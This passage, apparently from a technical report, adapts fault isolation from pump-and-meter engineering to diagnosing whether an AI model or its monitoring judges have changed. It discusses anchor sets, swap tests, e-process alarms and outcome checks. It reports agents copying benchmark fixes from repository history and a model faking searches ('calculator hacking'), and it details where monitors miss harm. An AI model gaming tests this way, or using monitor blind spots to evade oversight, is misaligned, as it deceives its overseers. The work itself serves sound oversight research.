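| Pump fault against a fault shared by both meters | 2 | 2 | No |
| Pump fault against separate faults in both meters | 3 | 3 | No |

For the shared fault, the reason is that subtracting the list for x from the list for c gives (1, 0, 0), which is also the list for the pump fault.

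The last row of the table concerns simultaneous faults. Suppose the instruction is 50 and the meters read 53 and 55. Three different pairs of faults fit these readings perfectly. The pump may be delivering 3 too much while meter 2 reads 2 too high, the pump may be delivering 5 too much while meter 1 reads 2 too low, or the pump may be fine while the meters read 3 and 5 too high. If a third meter read 53, only the first pair would fit, unless three parts had failed.

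To isolate every fault even when all of them may occur together, the survey requires that

rank [H F] = number of faults + rank H,

where F holds the lists of all the faults. For the pump with its three separate faults, the left side is 3 and the right side is 3 + 1 = 4, so the condition fails. It also implies that a system needs at least as many measured outputs as possible faults. The pump has two outputs and three possible faults, and buying more meters doesn't help, because each new meter adds one output and one more thing that can break. Isolation in such a system therefore rests on the assumption that only a few parts fail at once.

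### Noise and the choice of threshold

The analysis so far assumes exact readings. Real meters fluctuate, so residuals are rarely exactly zero, and engineers report a fault only when a residual passes a threshold. As with an AI monitor, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. The rank condition ignores both the fluctuations and the threshold, so a fault that meets it may still go undetected in practice.

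As an illustration, suppose each meter's random errors are independent of the other's and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 litre a minute. If the engineer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm from r₁, the threshold must be about 2.6. If meter 1 then develops a fault of 3 litres a minute, r₁ misses it in 34% of readings. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the threshold to about 3.3, and r₁ then misses the fault in 61% of readings.

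Averaging reduces random noise. The mean of nine readings fluctuates only a third as much as a single reading, so a fault of 3 would almost never go undetected at the 1% setting. But the engineer has to wait for the nine readings, and averaging doesn't remove an error in the model, just as it doesn't remove a monitor's bias. Engineers can also use records from healthy operation to design a residual that is less sensitive to errors in the model, but Sheikhi and colleagues note that this tends to make it less sensitive to faults as well.

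### Why small faults are harder to isolate than to detect

Engineers can detect a fault when one residual exceeds its threshold, but to isolate it by its pattern, they need several residuals to fall on the correct side of their thresholds at the same time. The third residual is also noisier than the others because it contains the random errors of both meters, so its threshold has to be about 3.6 to keep false alarms at 1%.

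With a fault of 3 in meter 1, at least one of the three residuals exceeds its threshold in about 69% of readings. The correct pattern, 101, appears in only about 30%. In another 36%, only r₁ exceeds its threshold, which gives the pattern 100 and matches no row of the table. With a fault of 6, detection is almost certain and the correct pattern appears in about 95% of readings.

Nyberg and Frisk read incomplete patterns more cautiously. They still count a residual above its threshold as evidence, but one below it may not have responded to the fault. On that reading, the pattern 100 rules out only meter 2, because a fault there can't move r₁. The pump and meter 1 both remain possible, and those are the two the engineer wanted to tell apart.

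Better use of the readings narrows, but doesn't close, the gap between detecting a fault and isolating it. Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk's *Quantitative Stochastic Fault Diagnosability Analysis* measures how different a fault's readings are from those of a healthy system, or from the most similar readings that another fault could produce. For the best residual, the score is half the square of the fault-to-noise ratio, so a fault half as large scores a quarter as much at the same noise level. In the paper's worked examples, isolating a fault never scores higher than detecting it and often scores lower.

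For the pump, their formula gives a score for distinguishing a fault in meter 1 from a pump fault that is half the score for distinguishing it from a healthy system. The engineer can detect the fault by comparing meter 1 with the instruction, which is exact, but has to compare it with meter 2, which has noise of its own, to rule out the pump. Ruling out the pump therefore takes about twice as many readings as detecting the fault with the same confidence, if the errors in the readings are independent.

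A graph of r₂ against r₁ shows the same thing. Faults in meter 1 move the point along the horizontal axis, and pump faults move it along the diagonal, 45 degrees away. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) bases its isolability conditions on angles like these. A fault shared by both meters also moves the point along the diagonal, so the angle between its direction and that of a pump fault is zero, and less noisy meters would not change that.

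When a fault has several rivals, the way its distances from them are combined matters. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) adds up a fault's distances from all the others, so a pump fault could score well because it differs from a fault in either meter, even though it looks identical to a fault shared by both. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) uses the distance to the closest rival, averaged over a stretch of time, and treats a value of zero as a fundamental limit. The closest rival seems the better guide, because a fault can't be diagnosed if even one rival looks identical to it.

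Watching a system for longer can separate faults that look alike at one moment. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) compares how a system's behaviour changes over time, because the differences between faults can accumulate. This works only if the faults develop differently, and the pump fault and the shared meter fault may not.

How easily engineers can identify a fault also depends on the machine's operating conditions. Eriksson and colleagues analysed a model of a heavy truck's diesel engine with 13 possible faults. A worn compressor is undetectable when no air is flowing through it, and a leak after the compressor becomes easier to detect as the pressure there rises. With the engine idling, a fuel injection fault was hardest to distinguish from a leak near the turbine and easiest to distinguish from a valve control fault. By their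 measure, the hardest distinction would take almost six times as many independent readings as the easiest.

*Fault Isolation in Data Driven Multivariate Process Monitoring* (Gorinevsky, 2015) used simulations to compare how often a method detects a fault with how often it identifies the faulty measurement. Each simulated system had ten inputs and five outputs, and one of these fifteen measurements was wrong. The method missed larger faults less than 0.01% of the time. But its top choice for the faulty measurement was correct less than 92% of the time on average at every fault size tested, and no more than 54% of the time at the smallest size.

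Gorinevsky's remedy is to report an ambiguity group, a list of all the faults that remain likely. The list can be made to include the true fault almost every time, but it gets longer as faults get smaller. The method also assumes only one thing is wrong.

Choosing the simplest explanation from such a list can be a mistake. In *Statistical Properties and Design Criterions for AI-Based Fault Isolation*, Nyberg and Krysander work through a system with the same three patterns as the pump. Applied to the pump, their example has small faults in both meters, and only r₁ and r₂ cross their thresholds. An engineer who prefers the explanation with the fewest faults would replace the healthy pump and still have two faulty meters. Nyberg and Krysander recommend discarding an explanation only when some of the parts it blames would be enough to explain the readings by themselves. That rule keeps two candidates,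 the pump alone and the two meters together.

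## Which cross-checks can separate an AI model from its monitor?

An engineer can predict a pump's flow from its instruction and check the pump against that prediction. But no equation predicts how a properly working language model will behave. If a user asks a well-behaved coding agent to clean up old branches, it might delete three of them, list them and let the user choose, or ask which ones the user means.

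Engineers who have no equation for a system's healthy behaviour sometimes infer that behaviour from records. Onnes argues that this method is unsuitable for monitoring AI systems, because records of normal output describe what a system usually does, not what people want from it. For example, if a loan-approval system has treated applicants unfairly from the start, unfair decisions will count as normal in its records.

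Even when people have set a standard, applying it requires judging what an action means. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, some agents ran "git log", a command that lists past changes to a repository, found the official fix there and copied it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". Running "git log" usually is routine, and the model identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

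Without an equation, an operator can still compare quantities that ought to stay the same.

### Fault patterns for two monitors

Suppose two monitors, A and B, read every transcript. The operator also has both monitors regularly re-score an anchor set, a fixed collection of transcripts with human labels. In the table, 1 means a clear departure from the usual value and 0 means no clear departure.

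| Cause | A's flag rate against its past | Disagreement between A and B | A against frozen labels | B against frozen labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model changed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault in A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fault in B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fault shared by A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The assigned work changed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two checks can't distinguish a fault shared by both monitors from a change in the monitored model. If monitors A and B run on the same underlying model and its provider updates it, both may start flagging twice as much while agreeing as often as before. The same would happen if the monitored model began to misbehave twice as often.

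The frozen labels separate these two causes. The monitored model adds nothing to the anchor set, so scores on that set can change only if the judge changes, as Li proves for quality judges. The pump with two badly calibrated meters lacked such a check.

Frozen labels don't help with the last row. Suppose a coding agent that has mostly fixed small bugs is now given database migrations, which involve far more deletion. The agent and both monitors haven't changed, but A's flag rate rises, and the pattern is 1000, the same as for a changed model.

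Real data also rarely give exact zeros and ones. Suppose two healthy monitors each flag 90% of misbehaviour and 2% of everything else, with independent errors. If the model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, the monitors disagree on about 4% of all transcripts. If it starts misbehaving in 20%, they disagree on about 7%, because they differ more often over misbehaviour than over acceptable conduct. A change in the model can therefore shift the result of the second check a little. A fault that made A flag half of everything at random would raise disagreement to 50%, so a large fault is still easy to tell from a change in the model. A fault in A can also leave its flag rate unchanged if new misses offset new false alarms.

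The table also cannot identify two causes at once. If the model changes and A breaks in the same week, the pattern is 1110, the same as for a fault in A alone. Li's procedure attributes the alarms to the judge whenever both kinds occur close together, because a changed judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the system. The operator has to resolve the problem with the judge and then check the system again.

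Frozen labels can mislead if the frozen items differ from the daily work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the update from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 made the judge clearly stricter on 48 chosen research proposals, by 0.30 standard deviations. On 220 others, the average shift was only 0.11, which could have been chance. Among those 220, the new judge was much stricter on the weakest third (0.80) and more lenient on the strongest third (0.43), and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. An anchor set of strong proposals would have shown the judge becoming more lenient, even though it had become stricter on weak ones. The study concerns quality scores, but an anchor set for misbehaviour could be just as unrepresentative.

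### Holding the work constant

Changes in the work a model is given are common enough to matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used fixed graders to check about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, from four releases of OpenAI's models, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between models, though the reverse was true for the kinds that changed most. Edits to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but a rise in flags after a launch is still weak evidence against the new model.

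They supply the missing check by taking an old conversation up to one of the user's messages, having the new model write the next reply, and grading it with the same grader as before. Since the conversations and the grader stay the same, a different flag rate points to the model. They also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's time and from its own, which isolates the effect of the change in conversations. That change alone would have made the predicted rates for GPT-5.4 wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

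The replay itself caused larger errors. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the gap to differences between the replay and the live product. An operator should therefore first replay the old model on its own conversations and check whether this reproduces the old rate.

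Another way to hold the work constant is to give several models the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues' tool groups similar actions and highlights those that one model performs unusually often. A person then decides whether they are misbehaviour. On Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a repository, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for reading the repository's history, which still contained the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. No monitor had to recognise the cheating, so the method can work even when all the monitors would miss the same behaviour. It is less likely to reveal misbehaviour that every model engages in equally often.

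### The swap test

Companies often replace a model and its monitor at about the same time. Suppose the flag rate was 2% before both changes and is 6% afterwards. The swap test has each monitor score both the old and the new transcripts. (The rates are illustrative.)

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old transcripts | 2% | 5% |
| New transcripts | 2.5% | 6% |

The rise of 4 percentage points then splits into three parts:

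Monitor's effect, on old transcripts: 5 − 2 = 3

Model's effect, under the old monitor: 2.5 − 2 = 0.5

Interaction: 6 − 5 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5

The interaction is the part of the rise that neither change produces alone. The new monitor adds 3 points on the old transcripts and 3.5 on the new ones, so the interaction is 0.5 points. Measured with the new monitor, the model's effect is 6 − 5 = 1 point instead of 0.5, because that comparison includes the interaction. Either way, blaming the model for the whole rise would overstate its effect at least fourfold.

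The size of the interaction depends on the scale. In ratios, the new monitor multiplies the flag rate by 2.5 on old transcripts and by 2.4 on new ones, so the interaction nearly disappears and its sign reverses. A large interaction would be a reason to suspect that the new monitor has trouble with the new model, but a half-point gap is not. A large interaction can arise even with an unchanged monitor if the transcripts it reads have changed.

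The "model's effect" here also includes the effect of any change in the work, since the new transcripts come from new tasks. The operator can remove the effect of the work by having the new model redo the old tasks and using those transcripts in the second row.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same layout with judges that had to pick the correct one of two answers. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones, then tested all the judges on both kinds. On mathematics problems, every judge trained on older answers did worse on the newer ones. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure accuracy and not just how often verdicts changed. Monitors for misbehaviour may not follow the same pattern.

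A monitor could quite plausibly have an effect as large as the one in the example. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching the judge's model changed its leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points when classifying answers as accurate or not. The judge's accuracy rarely changed much, so checking accuracy alone could have missed the shift.

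Detecting a small effect takes many transcripts. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new transcripts, the old monitor would flag about 20 of the old and 25 of the new, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10,000 of each, it would flag about 200 and 250, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The monitor's effect is easier to establish because both monitors read the same transcripts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares judges in this paired way, using only items on which both gave a readable verdict. Otherwise, a judge that often failed to give one could seem to have changed its standards.

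The operator also needs to know how much a monitor's verdicts vary when nothing has changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measured this by running each setup of its main judge at least twice on the same 500 prompts and their answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, repeating a run with the same Mistral version replaced about 45% of the top proposals on average, and the Mistral update added only about 14 percentage points to that turnover.

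The swap test does not show which monitor is right. The new one may be catching misbehaviour that the old one missed, or raising false alarms. Out of 1,000 old transcripts, the two monitors would disagree on 30 to 70, few enough for a person to read.

The old monitor must also still run, which is harder to ensure. *LLM Judges as Raters* recommends using dated versions of a judge where the provider offers them, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that even a dated version may not have fixed weights. An operator can avoid this problem by building the monitor on an open model and keeping a copy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) lists scores for older models beside the new ones and warns readers not to compare them directly with most scores in earlier reports, because graders, policies and datasets have changed. Such a list can show how changing the model affects scores under the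 current graders, but not how changing the graders affects them.

### Checks against recorded outcomes

An outcome check compares a monitor's verdict with a record of what happened, such as changed files, database entries, a server log or a software test result. A fault in the monitor can't alter that record, so if recorded harms per thousand sessions increase, a fault shared by the monitors can't be the reason.

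*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested how much such records add. One judge read the agent's transcript. Another, using the same model and list of harms, couldn't see the transcript but could inspect the files, accounts and other traces the agent left behind. The table covers 127 cases in which harm occurred.

| | Record judge caught it | Record judge missed it |
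|---|---:|---:|
| Transcript judge caught it | 66 | 10 |
| Transcript judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms, the record judge caught 78%, and the two together caught 86%. The record judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the transcript judge.

The 33 harms that only the record judge caught are the most useful for checking a monitor, because each is a proven miss by the transcript judge. In some, an agent had sent data to an unexpected destination while the transcript looked harmless. If such misses became more frequent on similar work, the operator would have good reason to suspect a fault.

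When a monitor raises an alarm and the record looks clean, the alarm may be false, or the agent may have tried to cause harm and failed. In eight of the 10 harms that only the transcript judge caught, the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but left its environment unchanged. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) describes the same problem with scripts that inspect the final state, which count a failed attempt at harm as safe.

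The timing of the check also matters. The record judge missed one deletion because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, and it missed a keylogger because it checked before the effects appeared. A single judge given both the transcript and the record missed more harm overall than the record judge, and in one set of 150 runs it made about half as many tool calls. Separate verdicts also let an operator see where the transcript and the record disagree.

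When the harm is a definite fact, a fixed rule can check for it. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared workspaces, uses rules to check, for example, whether an email reached its recipient or a shared file contains a passphrase. Only 264 of its 4,188 safety assessments, about 6%, needed a language-model judge. In *SABER* (2026), a similar test for coding agents, the judge can add violations but can't overturn one that a rule has found. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules and judges with action records, service logs and snapshots of the environment. A basic language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations this combination found.

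But the designers of these tests knew in advance which harms to look for. As Setia and colleagues point out, a rule that checks one location will miss the stolen file if the agent writes it under another name. Rules also can't determine what a user meant. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a safety test that uses rules for violations it can verify directly and a language-model judge where the request or the action needs interpretation. In those cases, the operator is again checking one judgement against another. Test results have a similar weakness. On Commit0, copied code counted as success until someone looked at how the agent had obtained it.

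### What the operator must have kept

Most of these checks are impossible to set up after an alarm, because they depend on material from before it.

| Check | Material to keep |
|---|---|
| Flag rate against its past | Dated verdicts, with the monitor's version, prompt and threshold |
| Disagreement between monitors | Both verdicts on each transcript, including failures to give one |
| Frozen labels | The exact items, their human labels and each monitor's original scores |
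| Replay of old tasks | The requests, the files as they stood, and past tool calls with their results |
| Swap test | Complete old transcripts and a working copy of the old monitor |
| Recorded outcomes | The state before and after each session, and logs the agent can't edit |

Replaying an agent's work takes the most material, because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate those tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff, then asked another model to tell a real session from a simulated one. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the imitating model also had the code from the right date, the original session, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

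Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But whenever their program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded the answer as "A", and it saved neither the raw replies nor a record of these failures. Without rerunning the experiment, they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from correcting these default answers.

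## How do fixed test items with known answers show that a monitor has changed?

An anchor set can reveal a fault shared by every monitor, but only if the operator decides how often to re-score it and how large a difference in the scores counts as a change. In *Who Drifted*, Li works out both for judges that grade quality.

### Re-scoring known items beside the live stream

In Li's arrangement, a cheap judge scores every response an AI product gives, and a stronger judge scores about 30% of them. A statistical process combines the scores and raises the main alarm if quality falls. After every five live responses, the stronger judge also re-scores one item from an anchor set of 200 human-rated items. The human ratings stay fixed, and the anchors never appear in the live stream.

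For each anchor, Li subtracts the human score from the judge's score. If the judge has always scored 0.1 above people, its baseline gap is 0.1, and only a later move away from that baseline counts as evidence that the judge has changed.

The judge's old scores on the fixed items would be enough to detect a change. The human labels are the same before and after, so they cancel out of the comparison with the baseline and leave only the average change in the judge's scores. The operator still needs the labels to find out whether the change is for the worse, because a new version that agrees better with people can also set off the alarm.

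### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Running an ordinary significance test after each new anchor score, and raising an alarm when the result passes the usual 5% threshold, makes a false alarm more likely with every test. The 5% false alarm rate applies only to a single test planned in advance.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates 200 tosses of a fair coin and tests for bias at five points. At least one of the tests wrongly finds bias in 16.5% of runs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a school trial whose treatment had no effect, and finds that 100 checks of the data as it came in produced a false positive 37.6% of the time. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that if the checks never stop, a false alarm is typically certain eventually.

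A stricter threshold would help if the operator knew how many checks there would be, but monitoring has no planned end date. Li therefore uses an anytime-valid method, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that people can check the evidence as often as they like and stop for any reason without invalidating the guarantee. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how quickly the method detects a real change.

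### Betting that the judge has changed

The method keeps a running evidence score, called an e-process, which behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets before each anchor that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair and the money stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning 1 into 200 in a fair game. A high score is therefore evidence that the judge has changed.

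Scores run from 0 to 1, so the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Li rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which halves every change:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ(q₀ − g)]

Here q₀ is the baseline average of g, and λ is the size of the bet. A second process, with the sign reversed, accumulates evidence that the judge has become more lenient. The bet may depend on earlier anchors but not on the one about to be scored, and Li caps it so that the evidence cannot fall below zero.

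Suppose a judge grades five rubrics, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of ever wrongly reporting a change in the judge. Five rubrics and two directions make ten processes. Each gets a tenth of the budget, 0.5%, so the alarm threshold is 1/0.005 = 200. Now let the judge become harsher by 0.1 on one rubric. The rescaled gap falls by 0.05, and with a bet of 1 each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.05. The number of anchors needed is

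n = ln 200 / ln 1.05 ≈ 108.6,

or 109 in practice. After 50 anchors the evidence is still only about 11. With one anchor for every five live responses, 545 responses will have gone by before the alarm. A bet of 2, roughly the largest the cap allows when the baseline is near 0.5, would cut the number of anchors to 56. Real scores vary from item to item, which usually makes detection slower than this.

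Li sets the bet from the average shift seen so far, so the bet may be too small when a monitor changes after running well for a long time. If the average covers the whole history, then after 1,000 healthy anchors and 100 changed ones it will be only about an eleventh of the real shift. Li's experiments don't test this, because the change always comes after at most 60 anchors.

The guarantee also depends on an exact baseline. Schirmer and colleagues describe an e-process that raises alarms about a language model's answers, not its monitor, and its guarantee is weaker because the formula includes an estimated quantity. Li avoids this problem by having the original judge score every anchor and storing the results. But the experiments reuse stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an item the same score, which a live judge often doesn't do. An operator would be wise to score the anchors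 several times before fixing the baseline, because a small error in it looks like a small permanent change, and a process that runs long enough may report it.

### Two alarms and three verdicts

A judge that has become harsher can set off the main alarm even if the product has not got worse. So when the main alarm goes off first, Li waits for a fixed number of further live responses, called the guard window, to see whether the anchors set off an alarm too.

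| Main alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| Yes | No, or only after the guard window | System |
| Yes | Before the main alarm or within the window | Judge |
| No | Yes | Judge |

Li tested the rule on two public datasets. HelpSteer2 has 1,498 responses by AI assistants, rated by people on five rubrics, and TL;DR has 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 responses, and any change came after the 300th. Li allowed each kind of alarm a 10% chance of being raised falsely, so the threshold for the judge was 100 on HelpSteer2.

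In the first judge change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without notice. Li calls this a version bump, though Flash is also a smaller model. Flash was slightly more lenient on most rubrics, by up to 0.07. In the second change, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the judge but received the stricter scoring prompt, which lowered its average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.

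| What changed | Intended verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The product got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge model | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, window of 50 | Judge | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, window of 300 | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Half of the runs with the stricter prompt also contained a real decline in the product, for which the intended verdict is still "judge".

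The 60 out of 60 figure is slightly too high. A separate comparison that excludes alarms raised before the change gives 97%, so two of the 60 were probably false alarms that happened to count as successes. The new model could not have caused a wrong "system" verdict by itself, because it was more lenient and the main alarm responds only to falling scores, so the stricter prompt is the better test of whether the rule attributes alarms to the right cause.

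The same comparison included two older methods, both applied to the anchor scores. One was a rolling significance test, which Li describes as the industry standard. The other was Page–Hinkley, which adds up departures from a baseline. Its threshold was set using 60 streams without a change. The table gives the HelpSteer2 results.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
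|---|---:|---:|---:|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

When the rolling test worked, it detected the stricter prompt after a median of 138 responses, compared with 370 for the e-process. But an operator could hardly act on its alarms, because it also raised them in three quarters of the streams without a change. On TL;DR, it raised false alarms in 67% of such streams.

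Li's main arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every response, or roughly $1.00 per thousand responses instead of $1.56 at the prices Li assumes. Using the widest window costs somewhat more. A cheaper version costs 21% as much as full scoring by the strong judge, but it misses most real declines in the product. These figures exclude the cost of the human ratings, which came with the datasets.

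### The race between the two alarms

A changed judge affects the live scores and the anchor scores at the same time, so the two alarms are in a race. The rule wrongly blames the product if the main alarm wins by more than the guard window:

P(system | judge changed) = P(T_main + W < T_anchor)

T_main and T_anchor are the times of the two alarms, and W is the length of the window. In one experiment, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a window of 50. With 200 anchors re-scored every five responses, the rule attributed the change to the product in none of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 6 of 120 on TL;DR. With only 50 anchors re-scored every 20 responses, it did so in 98 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 on TL;DR. The sparse anchors usually did reveal the change, but only after the rule had attributed it to the product.

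Improving the main alarm can therefore make the verdicts worse. On HelpSteer2, Li raised the strong judge's share of the live stream from a sparse setting to 30% and left the anchors unchanged. Wrong "system" verdicts after the stricter prompt rose from 3% to 33%. An operator who increases live scoring needs to increase anchor scoring too.

Widening the guard window takes fewer resources than the other remedies and doesn't add false reports of a judge change. However, it delays the reaction to a real decline by up to 300 live responses at the widest setting. That delay may be a few seconds for a busy chatbot, but it is about two weeks for an agent that runs twenty long jobs a day.

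### A real decline behind a judge change

When the stricter prompt coincided with a real decline on HelpSteer2, the rule with a window of 300 returned "judge" in 53 of 60 runs. Li counts these as correct, but an operator who took "judge" to mean that the product was fine would have been wrong all 53 times. In the other seven runs, which count as mistakes, the rule attributed the change to the product, which had indeed got worse.

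Widening the window from 50 to 300 raised hidden declines from 41 to 53, so the setting that keeps the product from being wrongly blamed also hides more real declines. Such coincidences will be common wherever a company updates its model and monitor together. After a "judge" verdict, the operator still has to compare old and new responses using one judge, as in the swap test.

The anchors can also fail to show a change in the judge that is limited to one topic. Li pools all topics in one anchor process, so if the judge became lenient only about code, the average would shift much less than the judge's verdicts on code. A separate process for each topic would show the change more clearly, but each would have fewer anchors and a higher threshold.

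### Choosing inputs that separate the faults

Re-scoring an anchor is like taking the flow meter off the pump and running a known 50 litres a minute through it on a bench. The pump isn't involved, so if the meter reads 45, the meter is wrong. Engineers would class this as active diagnosis, because the tester chooses the input.

Sheikhi and colleagues consider active diagnosis most valuable when the signal is weak compared with the noise, or when a fault looks much like an ordinary disturbance. One approach is to model the healthy system and each possible fault, then search for the input that makes the models' outputs differ most. This search is usually hard to solve exactly. According to their survey, if the system is linear and the model is perfect, all inputs are equally good for estimating a fault that adds something to a signal. A well-chosen input can help greatly when the fault multiplies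 a signal.

Similarly, if a monitor adds one point to every severity score, almost any anchor will show the change. If it has become lenient only about deletions, the anchor set must include deletions. If the operator sees only whether the monitor raised an alarm, borderline anchors are the most sensitive, because a small shift changes the verdict only on items close to the threshold. People often disagree about how to label borderline items, but this matters less for detecting change than for testing accuracy, because the labels cancel out when the monitor's earlier and later verdicts are compared.

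Engineers can also disable a detector on purpose to test whether an alarm depends on it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent system in which 67 checks had been executing empty strings for months, so they checked nothing. The system's developers now switch off each of six detectors in turn and confirm that the problem it normally catches gets through. All six passed, so each alarm does depend on the detector meant to raise it. The same detectors caught none of four new kinds of problem. An anchor set likewise cannot show how a monitor handles conduct that none of its items contains.

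### Anchors for a monitor of misbehaviour

Li tested judges that grade quality, and a monitor that looks for misbehaviour would need a different mix of anchors. Suppose a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, and anchors are labelled 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for acceptable behaviour. The gap between the monitor's output and the label is then −1 for a miss and +1 for a false alarm. If an update causes more of both, they can cancel out and leave the average gap unchanged even though the monitor has got worse. Running separate processes for misbehaving and acceptable anchors avoids this. With two groups and two directions, a 5% budget gives a threshold of 80.

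Suppose the monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. With a bet of 1, each missed anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.45 and each one caught multiplies it by 0.95. At the old sensitivity these average exactly 1:

0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1

At the new sensitivity, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.05 on average, as in the earlier example. But the factors now vary, and because they are multiplied together, the evidence typically grows by only about 3.4% per anchor. Reaching 80 therefore takes about 130 re-scorings of misbehaving anchors, compared with about 90 at a steady 5%.

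An anchor set with the same mix as live traffic would make this very slow. If 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a set of 200 would hold two examples, and getting 130 re-scorings of misbehaviour would take about 13,000 re-scorings in all. The operator therefore has to include a much higher share of misbehaviour than the monitor normally sees.

### Fake bombs in real baggage

Airports face the same shortage of real cases. Many use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Security officers press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The airport inserted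 fakes into 2.9% of bags.

They found that about 100 fake images per officer were enough for a first indication of who was performing better, as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%. The results also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer one standard deviation better at finding fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which is good evidence that planted items can measure the real task. However, the officers found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a 90% score on fakes would overstate how many real threats they catch.

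Detection rates rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had learned the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. The rise also made the test less informative, because officers with nearly perfect scores are hard to tell apart. By the last half-year, the test needed 189 images per officer to be as reliable as it had been with 93 in the first. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images first when the average detection rate approaches 90%. Similarly, anchors that a monitor always gets right can show only a large decline.

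Some of the fakes are also easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer could learn to look for badly inserted images and score well without getting better at finding bombs.

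### Stale, leaked and recognisable anchors

A language model may notice planted items too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines whether models can tell tests from real use. The researchers reran tasks from their colleagues' Claude Code sessions in a test environment, which separates clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. They suspect that some clues are unavoidable, because nobody yet uses models in many of the dangerous situations. The study concerns models that act, not monitors, but an operator could run a similar check by mixing anchors with live transcripts and asking the monitor which are which.

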